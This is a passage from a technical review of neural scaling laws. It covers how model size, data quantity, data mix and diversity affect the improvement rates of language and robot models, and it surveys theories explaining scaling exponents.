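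They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two invented tasks mixed in. One was to compare symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of these tasks, and they could also solve examples not in the training data. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often pushed along the same direction as learning the comparison task. The similarity averaged 0.10 but varied widely. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it was almost zero, so ordinary text barely interfered.

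Both invented tasks follow rules, yet the rare versions still needed a large model, so the contrast between facts and rules is only part of the explanation. Rarity alone can make a skill depend on model size, and most facts are rare, while the basic patterns of code appear constantly. The result for rare programming languages also fits this explanation. Developers may therefore be able to teach a small model a rare task by including more examples of it, which Huang and colleagues suggest could be more efficient than enlarging the model. They did not test this on frontier-sized models, or on small models trained on far more tokens than usual.

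### Applying a rule to longer problems

A rule may take little room to store and still be hard to apply to a long problem. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on four tasks: adding a list of numbers, finding the item at a given position in a list, deciding whether a string had an even or odd number of ones (parity), and checking whether brackets were properly nested. The problems had 2 to 500 items.

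Accuracy fell with the number of items, n, according to

accuracy = floor + (start − floor)·e^(−n/ν)

Here ν is roughly the length of problem the model can handle. It grows with model size N as N^β, where β is a scaling exponent for capability, not loss. For each task, the table uses the better-fitting of two statistical models, at the recommended sampling setting.

| Task | ν at 1.5 billion | ν at 70 billion | Exponent β (95% interval) |
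|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 363 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) |
| Finding an item | 75 | 679 | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) |
| Parity | 25 | 103 | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) |
| Brackets | 27 | 34 | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) |

According to these exponents, a model with ten times the parameters can add lists about 4.9 times as long but check bracket strings only about 1.2 times as long. All four tasks have simple rules, so the compressibility of a rule does not determine how much size helps in applying it. A theoretical measure of how much information a model must combine across the input does not determine this either. Parity and finding an item are easy by that measure, and Laber and colleagues conjecture that addition and brackets are both hard, yet size helps much more with addition than with brackets.

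The low exponents for parity and brackets are uncertain. Both tasks have two possible answers, so large models that fail still get about half right by guessing, while small ones often give no answer. The better-fitting statistical model allows for this difference, while the other assumes the same minimum accuracy for every size and gives an exponent of 0.69 for both tasks, the same as for addition. The five models also differ in more than size, because the 70-billion-parameter model is built on Llama and the other four on Qwen.

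### Limits of the evidence

Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. The four tasks above show that the benefit of size can vary greatly even among simple kinds of reasoning, so a result for code may not apply to mathematics or planning. Their largest compute budget was about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's, and they varied the data mix only at their smallest budget. For factual questions, the advantage of more parameters over more data was greatest at small budgets, and it may be smaller in frontier models.

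These experiments also measure what a model learns in its initial training. Later training can improve reasoning a great deal without making the model larger, but it seems to add little factual knowledge. Li tested 30 pairs of models and found that letting the model reason before answering raised factual scores by only 2.3 points on average. Later training can even lower the measured score, because a more cautious model declines to answer more often.

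Retrieval can reduce the need for a larger model, because a model that can look facts up does not have to store them. Collado-Montañez and colleagues tested models mainly on questions about a supplied passage. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored highest, at 80%, while the largest Qwen model, with 33 billion parameters, scored 70%.

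## How the mix and diversity of training data change the rate

A scaling law that only counts tokens does not distinguish code from novels. The experiments on code and factual questions showed that the kind of data affects which model size is best. It also affects how quickly a skill improves as the amount of data grows.

### Quantity, composition, diversity and repetition

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 billion tokens. Code from 1,000 software projects makes up 20% of them, web pages make up the rest, and no text appears twice. The developer could change one property of the data and leave the others alone:

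- To change the quantity, use 20 billion tokens, with the same share of code and new text from the same projects and websites.
- To change the composition, keep 10 billion tokens but raise the share of code to 40%.
- To change the diversity, keep 2 billion tokens of code but take them from 100,000 projects, with less from each.
- To change the repetition, take 5 billion distinct tokens from the same sources and train on them twice.

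The size, mix, diversity and repetition of training data usually change together. A larger web collection includes more websites, and a developer who wants more code than the collection contains has to repeat some of the code. If a study only reports better results from a larger data set, readers can't tell which change was responsible.

### A scaling law with an adjustment for each source

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis estimated how different sources of training data affect the rate of improvement (*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, 2026). They used 52 open models with publicly documented training data, ranging from 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the data into eight types of source (books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and the web) and tested the models on 11 benchmarks. Thirty of the models came from a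 project that had trained several versions on different data, some of them on data without code.

For each benchmark, their law is

loss = E + A/N^α + (B/D^β) · ∏ (u_k·D)^(−γ_k·u_k)

Here u_k is the share of tokens from source k, γ_k is that source's adjustment for the benchmark, and ∏ means that the terms for all the sources are multiplied together. If every adjustment is zero, this is the Hoffmann formula. Collecting the powers of D gives the data exponent for a particular mix:

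data exponent = β + Σ u_k·γ_k

Each source therefore raises or lowers the exponent in proportion to its share. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the adjustment is +0.47 for code and −0.45 for web text. Moving 10% of the tokens from web text to code would raise the exponent by about 0.09. Hamidieh and colleagues replaced each loss with a value based on the model's rank before fitting the adjustments, so that figure applies to the converted scale.

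On HumanEval, the data exponent was 0.45 for models trained on the full mix and 0.18 for models trained without code. Halving the data term therefore takes about 4.7 times as much data with the full mix (2^(1/0.45)) and about 47 times as much without code (2^(1/0.18)).

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Models with more parameters usually had more training tokens too, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The best data exponent varied by a factor of ten across fits of nearly equal quality. The models trained with and without code also ranged only from 150 million to 1 billion parameters. Hamidieh and colleagues report that the gap between them held as the models grew, but this could partly reflect a different starting level.

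The adjustments make predictions much more accurate. On models left out of the fit, size and token count alone explained 41% of the variation on HumanEval, and adding the mix of sources raised this to 92%.

### Pairs of sources

A second version of the law accounts for interactions between two sources. When the interaction is positive, the model behaves as if it had trained on extra tokens, and the scarcer source limits how many. The largest positive interactions were between code and science and between code and mathematics. The clearest negative one was between mathematics and books. Web pages and books showed no interaction, even though they resemble each other more than code and mathematics do, so similarity of subject doesn't explain the pattern.

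The evidence for these interactions is thin. Adding them raised the median share of variation explained across benchmarks from 90.6% to 91.2%, but the mean fell from 90.6% to 90.3%.

All these estimates are associations, because the researchers did not choose what most of the models trained on. The 52 mixes differ mainly in how much code they contain and in how much text they contain from books, science and law. The shares of those last three tend to rise together, so an apparent effect of books could come from the scientific or legal text, or from something else that the developers of models trained on more books did. Mathematics never exceeds a few percent of any mix, so any estimate of its effect at higher shares is an extrapolation.

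Hamidieh and colleagues tested their predictions by training new models on mixes that the law predicted would be good or bad for a particular benchmark. For HumanEval, the good mix was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the bad one was 50% books and 40% encyclopedias. A balanced mix had equal shares of every source. The table gives the loss on correct answers in bits per byte, so lower is better.

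| Test | Parameters | Predicted good mix | Balanced mix | Predicted bad mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
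| IFEval | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted good mix beat the predicted bad mix in all six comparisons. This was a fairly easy test, since few people would expect training on encyclopedias to improve programming more than training on code. Comparison with a balanced mix is a harder test. The balanced mix beat the predicted good mix once and clearly lost to the predicted bad mix once. The researchers chose the mixes using only the single-source adjustments, so the experiment did not test the interactions between pairs of sources.

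### How much code to include

A data mix that helps one skill can hurt another. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and trained a program to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks. Giving the program details of each model's training data and design, as well as its size and token count, reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

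The share of code was one of the most useful details. Above roughly 20–25% code, the program predicted large gains on HumanEval but lower scores on several language tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A share of 15–25% seemed the best compromise. This is also an association, from models released between 2019 and 2024, so it is a weak guide to the best share for a new model. Much smaller shares of other data can matter too. For example, stray bilingual text affected PaLM's translation.

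### A threshold in the number of tasks

Diversity can determine whether more data help at all. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough that they could calculate the best possible predictions.

Each task in the experiment is a hidden list of eight weights. The model sees examples that each consist of eight numbers and their weighted sum, with some noise added, and has to predict the sum for the next eight numbers. It can either memorise the lists of weights used in training and find those that fit the examples, or work out the weights from the examples themselves. Only the second method works well on new tasks.

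The researchers varied the number of distinct tasks while keeping the total number of training sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, the model memorised them and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions gradually moved closer to those of the general method.

The researchers then gave the model more examples of the same tasks. When the number of tasks was just below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, the extra examples moved the model towards memorising those tasks and made it worse at new ones. Above the threshold, the extra examples made the model better at new tasks, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

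The threshold depends on the model and the problem. A smaller model's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less room to memorise. Doubling the number of weights in each task roughly doubled the threshold, even though the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. A model can therefore learn the general method from a tiny sample of the possible tasks. It is unclear how this applies to language models, because there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a collection of text.

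### New places and objects in robot training

In robotics, researchers can count places, objects and demonstrations separately. Lin et al. (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used hand-held grippers to record people pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They collected up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. They trained robot controllers on subsets of this data and tested them in eight new places with new objects.

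The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of place–object pairs. The benefit of more demonstrations levelled off at about 50 per pair (about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32).

Lin et al. then tried 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on two other tasks. In new places, the robot succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding towels and 90% at unplugging a charger. Four people had collected the data in one afternoon. The fitted law predicts that a near-perfect score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many, although this prediction extrapolates from only six data points.

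Variety also helps when a robot learns many tasks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, drew three samples of equal size from a collection of over a million robot recordings. They trained a model on each sample, then fine-tuned all three on the same four tasks.

| Training sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10% of the scenes | 0.33 |
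| The 10% of tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| 10% of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |
| The whole collection | 0.58 |

Sampling from every task worked better than choosing the relevant tasks, even though the sample included fewer recordings of the tested skills. The gain of 0.10 was nearly as large as the further gain of 0.12 from using the whole collection, which has ten times as many recordings.

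### Larger collections of robot and human video

Several newer studies train robot models on first-person video of people using their hands. In *EgoScale* (2026), average task completion on real robots rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that errors in predicted actions fell steadily as the video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours, and attributes this to the video's diversity. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a similar trend with robot data, drawn from 270,000 hours recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. But more hours usually include more places and activities, so these trends don't separate the effect of quantity from that of diversity.

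Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, separated the effect of more hours of data from the effect of broader coverage. They drew two series of 100-, 500- and 1,000-hour sets from the same 5,000-hour collection. In the first series, coverage grew with the hours, from 62 tasks and 222 scenes at 100 hours. In the second, every set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. After training a model on each set, they trained all the models on the same robot demonstrations and tested them in simulation. In tests with new backgrounds, each tenfold increase in hours raised the success rate by 4.7 points more when coverage grew than when it stayed constant.

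Ma and colleagues conclude that developers should increase diversity and hours together. The line is steeper when both increase, but it is steeper because it starts lower, since both series end with the same 5,000-hour set. Judging by the slopes, 100 hours spread over all the tasks beat 100 hours of 62 tasks by roughly 8 points. A developer with only 100 hours should therefore spread them over all the tasks.

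Fresh video is also better than repeated video. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) trained models on between a quarter and all of a 7,831-hour collection, using the same number of training steps for each and repeating the smaller sets to reach that number. Performance on four real-robot tasks rose with every increase in fresh hours. But repetition can sometimes make sudden learning happen earlier.

The benefit of more video depends on what the test measures. In a second model design, Ma and colleagues increased the video from 100 to 50,000 hours. Success in familiar conditions stayed between 87% and 89%, but success with new backgrounds rose from 49% to 73%. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that more video improved predictions of wrist movements more than those of finger movements. Model size may also limit the gains. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a result in which models with about 1 billion parameters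 stopped improving with more data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving.

### When sources interfere

Adding different data can also make a model worse. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) started with a public collection of recordings from many kinds of robot and added more varied recordings from other real robots. Success on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, fell from 54.7% to 48.8%.

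One cause of interference is that sources record the same action in different ways. Ma and colleagues trained two models on the same 1,000 hours of video from four sources, one with the original descriptions of hand movements and the other with all of them converted to common coordinates. The conversion raised the success rate with new backgrounds from 43.2% to 52.2%. Different formats can't be the only cause, because the decline on RoboCasa occurred even though the actions were already in a single format.

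Differences between demonstrators can also cause problems. Two people may move a cup along the same path at different speeds, so the model sees nearly the same image with two different correct answers. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the recordings for speed, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as they gained from 2.5 times the data. They kept the differences in path, since different paths can work equally well.

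Unrelated sources also compete for space in a small model. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 12.9 million parameters to memorise two phonebooks, each with 80,000 random names and 22-digit numbers. The digits alone in the two phonebooks contain about 0.9 bits per parameter, close to the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts stated 100 times. When training was limited and the phonebooks had little or no overlap, it was best to spend 20–40% of the training on both and then train a separate copy on each. When the phonebooks were identical, it was best to train on both throughout.

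### When concentration helps

Variety helps most when a model will face conditions missing from its training data. It does not guarantee success outside the training range, as experiments with the video models trained on simulated physics showed. When the task is narrow and known in advance, the model may instead need many more examples of that task.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a hole and found that its failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. The exponent depended on how tightly the peg fitted. With 10 millimetres of clearance it was 0.72, so halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With 4 millimetres it was 0.19, so halving the failure rate took about 38 times as many.

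Xu and colleagues' fits also imply a limit of about 2.35 millimetres, below which no number of demonstrations would be enough for that set-up. A wrist camera or better demonstrations lowered the limit, so at high precision, improving the equipment can help more than collecting more data. They did not test whether demonstrations of other tasks would have helped.

Developers can also start with varied data and specialise later. Seto and colleagues divided a large collection of web text into 16 groups by subject, trained one model on everything, and then trained a separate copy on each group. With large compute budgets, a single model trained on everything needed up to 50 times as much data to reach the same loss as the specialised copies. Part of this advantage probably comes from the copies being able to store more information, because together they have 16 times as many parameters. Larger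 models needed more shared training before it was worth splitting them into copies. The best amount of shared training also grew with the compute budget, but it made up a smaller fraction of the total.

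## Theories of why scaling exponents differ

A fitted scaling law describes how fast performance on a task improves but doesn't explain the rate. A theory that derived the exponent from properties of the training data could predict the rate before anyone trained a large model. Three such theories use different properties: how often each piece of knowledge is needed to predict text, how many dimensions the data vary along, and how much distant words help to predict the next one.

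### How often text uses each piece of knowledge

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a sequence of numbers. Their quantization model makes three assumptions:

- A model either has a piece or lacks it, and its loss depends on which pieces it has.
- Models learn the most useful pieces first, so extra parameters or data add pieces further down the same list.
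- The frequency with which text calls for each piece follows a power law.

If the kth most used piece has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), all the pieces after the first n have a combined frequency roughly proportional to n^(−α). A model that has learned only the n most used pieces makes extra errors whenever one of the others is needed, so its reducible loss is also roughly proportional to n^(−α).

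The exponents depend on how the number of pieces the model learns, n, grows with the number of parameters, N, and the amount of data, D. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the size exponent is α. If learning a piece takes a fixed number of examples, the rarest piece the model learns has a frequency proportional to 1/D. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the data exponent is α/(α+1). For example, if α is 0.35, the size exponent is 0.35 and the data exponent is 0.26.

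The same reasoning gives exponents for single tasks. Suppose two tasks draw on this list. One relies mostly on common pieces, so its use of piece k falls as k^(−1.7). The other relies more on rare pieces, so its use falls as k^(−1.2). The model still learns the pieces in the order set by the training text as a whole.

| | Task using common pieces | Task using rare pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Size exponent | 0.70 | 0.20 |
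| Data exponent | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the parameters | 80% | 37% |
| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the tokens | 70% | 29% |

If a task needed only pieces from one narrow stretch of the list, performance on it would not improve until the model reached that stretch. Reaching a stretch 100 times further down the list takes 100 times the parameters and about 500 times the data.

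Michaud and colleagues first tested the quantization model on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an even or odd number of ones, and the frequency of the kth most common subtask was proportional to k^(−1.4). Small networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. However, the measured exponent for training steps was about 0.45, rather than the predicted 0.29, because the rarer subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent, although it predicts the exponent for model size well.

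The test on real language models is much weaker. Across six Pythia models, loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that the frequency of the pieces falls with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Some groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a number sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial problem, where the true value was 1.4, the same method gave 1.1.

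The figure of 0.083 is also doubtful, because it comes from a fit with no floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted the same Pythia losses with a floor and got an exponent nearly twice as large. With that exponent, the expected value for the group sizes would be about 1.16, which is also within the margin of error. Since the theory passes the test with either exponent, the test is only weak evidence that the theory is right.

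The quantization model implies that the data exponent is always smaller than the size exponent, which is easier to check. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published fit the model fairly well. For their size exponent of 0.34, it predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and they reported 0.28. The corrected constants do not fit, because the model predicts a data exponent of 0.26 for the corrected size exponent of 0.35, and the corrected value is 0.37.

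The model also conflicts with the finding that factual questions and code have different compute-optimal splits between parameters and data. If parameters and data affect performance only through n, the split that gives the largest n is the best one for every skill. The conflict would disappear if facts took up more parameters than rules, but then frequency alone would no longer determine the order of learning.

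In the basic version, the scarcer of parameters and data limits the number of pieces. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared this with a version in which the two limits blend. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters with repeated passes over 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The blended version predicted losses better than both the basic version and the Hoffmann formula. A shortage of distinct text hurt large models more than small ones, an interaction that the Hoffmann formula leaves out.

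### How many dimensions the data vary along

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes the geometric theory. A photograph of a clock face may have thousands of pixels, but if only the two hands move, two numbers are enough to describe each photograph, so the data have an intrinsic dimension, d, of 2. The theory assumes that a network finds this low-dimensional description, divides it into small regions and makes a simple approximation within each one.

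The derivation starts with a cube in d dimensions, cut into smaller cubes with sides of length s. There are s^(−d) of these, and the number of parameters, N, limits how many the network can fit separately. If the network fits a straight-line approximation in each small cube, the error is proportional to s², and the loss, which depends on the squared error, is proportional to s⁴. Substituting s = N^(−1/d) gives

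reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

The size exponent is therefore 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. Halving s divides the loss by 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times as many for data with 4 dimensions and about a trillion times as many for data with 40.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. The distance from a new case to the nearest of D training examples is proportional to D^(−1/d), so it shrinks as examples are added. The loss depends on this distance in the same way as it depends on s, so the data exponent is also about 4/d when the network's approximation is good enough.

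To estimate d, Sharma and Kaplan ran examples through a trained network and recorded the numbers in its last layer before the output. Each example becomes a point, and the researchers compared the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space with more dimensions, there is more room just beyond the nearest neighbour, so the second tends to be only slightly further away. The share of points for which the ratio of the two distances is below μ is

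1 − μ^(−d)

The median ratio is 1.41 in 2 dimensions and 1.035 in 20. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions but usually underestimates higher ones.

The theory worked well when small networks learned to imitate randomly generated functions of 2 to 19 inputs, and for a simple classifier of small photographs. It worked less well for language. GPT models had a size exponent of about 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90. This doesn't contradict the theory, because they had predicted that the exponent could be higher than 4/d for data with a simpler structure than the derivation assumes. But the formula doesn't give the exponent for language. Language may not even have a single intrinsic dimension, since tokens from one passage varied along only about 7 dimensions, compared with more than 90 for tokens from different texts.

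Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, developed a later version of this theory that made better predictions. For transformers, the usual design for language models, they derived a data exponent of 2/(2+d) and a size exponent of 2/d. They trained 125-million-parameter models on three text datasets, and the predicted data exponents were within 0.02 of the measured ones. Their predictions of size exponents for existing models were less accurate.

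For data with 10 dimensions, one version of the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.4 and the other predicts 0.17, because they make different assumptions about how smoothly the right answer varies. A match with one formula is therefore only limited support for the general idea. Barkeshli and colleagues also object that text consists of separate tokens, with no obvious continuous space for a model to divide up.

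### How far back the useful context reaches

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of a collection of text. Both describe the effect of distance:

- The correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them, n, grows. Its strength is proportional to n^(−β).
- Uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With n preceding tokens, the uncertainty that further context could still remove is proportional to n^(−γ).

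(This β is a different quantity from the data exponent in the Hoffmann formula.)

A model can learn to use a distant token only if the training data reveal its connection with the next one. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to D^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n stands out from the noise when n^(−β) is larger than this, so the greatest usable distance is proportional to D^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

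reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). It is larger when correlations persist over longer distances (a small β), because the model can use distant tokens after less training. It is also larger when extra context removes uncertainty quickly (a large γ).

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within reach, so most of the remaining loss comes from context that is still too distant to use. Cagnetta and colleagues found support for this in predictions from up to 12 preceding tokens. Once the correlations at those distances were detectable, the loss on these predictions approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks.

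They measured β and γ for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For β, they counted how often each pair of tokens occurred at each distance apart. Counting is impractical for γ because almost every long passage is unique, so they trained models and measured how loss fell as the models saw more context. Different model designs gave similar values of γ.

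| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in uncertainty with context, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Fall in correlation with distance, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth in usable distance with 10 times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the data | 35% | 28% |

The researchers then trained models on increasing amounts of each text, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different amounts of context are all the same curve, stretched by amounts that depend only on β and γ. When the researchers rescaled the curves by those amounts, the curves nearly coincided. This is the strongest quantitative test of the three theories because the exponent formula has no constants to adjust for a better match.

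Tests of the theory cover only a small range, in which the usable context grew to a few tens of tokens. Current models can use contexts thousands of times as long. The correlations in WikiText follow two different power laws, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens. The theory does not cover the effect of model size.

This theory may share an origin with the quantization model. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) sets out assumptions under which a power law in word frequencies leads to a power law in uncertainty, which in turn leads to a scaling law. It does not determine the exponents' values.

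### Whether the exponents depend on the data at all

All three theories assume that the exponent comes from the structure of the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that for current language models the exponent comes mainly from how the models work. In their account, the size and data exponents are both about 1/3, whatever text the model is trained on, and the data mainly affect the coefficients.

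In one theory, the data exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As a model becomes confident in its predictions, softmax makes the updates from further training weaker, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. The size exponent comes from the shape of the network. One part of the loss is inversely proportional to the network's width, because the model has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions and they interfere with each other. Another part is inversely proportional to its depth, because the layers average out each other's errors. The number of parameters, N, is proportional to the depth times the square of the width. With the best proportions, depth grows in proportion to width, so both parts of the loss fall as N^(−1/3).

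The published and corrected data exponents for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3. Liu and Gore fitted the training-time exponent for four Pythia models and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. These results are for general text, so they do not show that every task has the same exponent. If all tasks had the same exponent, one task would lag behind another by a constant factor in data or parameters, as OpenBookQA lags behind HellaSwag.

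This view conflicts with the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and observed. Liu and Gore suggest that those values apply early in training, before models make confident predictions. The conflict may also arise because Cagnetta and colleagues compared their prediction with the total loss, without subtracting a floor. Leaving the floor in makes an exponent look smaller, as in the first Pythia fit.

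Studies using simplified data or models give each side some support. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, in which no frequencies followed a power law. The loss still followed a power law, so the data need not contain one. But a power law in the data can be enough to produce one in the loss. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a model that predicts each word from the previous one alone. They used the power law in word frequencies to derive how the model's loss depends on its width, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

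Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on artificial text of increasing complexity:

| Source of the training text | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Table of word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer language model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer language model | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The size exponent fell by half as the text became more complex, which is hard to reconcile with a universal value of 1/3. The data exponent hardly changed, which is hard to explain with theories that derive it from the structure of the text. The models were very small, so the results may not apply to large ones.

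### Predicting which task will improve faster

A forecaster using the quantization model to predict how fast a task improves would need to know which pieces the task uses and how common they are. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. That might be feasible for a narrow skill such as adding two numbers, but a task like translation uses a huge number of pieces. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), researchers can identify the pieces only after training, and the pieces often do not match any skill people would recognize. The quantization model also treats pieces as independent, although a language model can hardly learn long division before subtraction.

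The dimension of a data set is easier to measure in advance. Havrilla and Liao found that the estimate hardly depends on the size of the model used to make it, so researchers could measure the dimension with a small model and use it in forecasts about larger ones. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) instead calculates dimensions from published exponents and concludes that mathematics has a lower dimension than language. That conclusion cannot explain why loss falls faster on mathematics, because the faster fall is its only evidence.

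Cagnetta and colleagues predicted that loss would fall faster on TinyStories than on WikiText. However, the two predictions differ by 0.044, only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so the measurements do not firmly establish which loss falls faster. The comparison is also between separate models, each trained on one of the two collections of text. The formula has no term for the task, so it does not predict whether a single model will improve faster at translation than at physical reasoning.

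### Explaining the effect of data composition

In the quantization model, doubling code's share of the training data makes every piece of programming knowledge twice as common. This has the same effect on learning those pieces as doubling the amount of code, so it changes the coefficient but not the exponent. Fernandes and colleagues found this pattern in translation, where a language pair's share of the training examples affected only the coefficient.

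The exponent can change if the new mix changes the order in which a model learns pieces. A model trained on text without code learns them in order of their usefulness for other text, and the ones that matter for programming may be scattered late in that order. This would fit the lower data exponent that Hamidieh and colleagues estimated for programming problems when the mix contained no code. But the theory could have fit an unchanged exponent equally well, because nobody had measured the order beforehand.

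The geometric theory has a similar difficulty. Adding code gives the model more training examples from the same space, so the exponent for code should stay the same. The theory does predict that the source with the most dimensions will eventually determine how fast the average loss on a mix of sources improves. When Sharma and Kaplan combined a function of three inputs with a separate function of six, the network improved about as slowly as it would have on the six-input function alone.

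Bahri and colleagues found that merging the 100 categories of an image collection into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, but adding random noise to the images changed it considerably. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on how they are labeled. If so, performance at naming an animal's species and at naming its broader group from the same photographs would improve at the same rate from different starting points. The effect of noise may not carry over to text, because Bansal and colleagues found about the same exponent for translation with and without random errors in the training sentences.

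The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues offers the most direct way to calculate the effect of data composition, since β and γ can be measured for any mix. If a new mix lowered WikiText's β from 0.94 to 0.80 and left γ unchanged, the predicted exponent would rise from 0.14 to 0.17. The published tests used one collection at a time and measured loss on the same kind of text as in training, so they don't show whether the formula can explain how adding code affects performance on mathematics.

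### From loss to a named capability

The theories mostly predict average loss rather than success at a particular task. The geometric theory has some success at predicting task performance on images, because the error rate of Sharma and Kaplan's photograph classifier fell with nearly the same exponent as its loss. The quantization model can describe a capability as a set of pieces, but forecasting that capability requires a list of the pieces, which is missing. The context-based formula averages over every token in a text, including the many that are irrelevant to any given capability.

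*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) partly links predicting tokens to completing tasks. For 24 models from four families, the researchers measured how often the model's first choice was the correct next token. The negative logarithm of that share fell as a power of model size, with an exponent slightly below 0.1. If a task requires m correct tokens in a row and errors are independent, the chance of success is that share raised to the power m. Raising the share from 90% to 95% would then raise the success rate on a ten-token answer from about 35% to 60%.

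The exponent for this ranking measure is close to the one for loss, and Yue and colleagues note that no established theory explains why. Their calculation also treats all tokens alike. In a physics solution, most tokens may be routine wording and a few may decide whether the answer is right. A forecaster would need the rate of improvement on those few, which still has to be measured on the task itself.

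## Why some capabilities appear suddenly, and when

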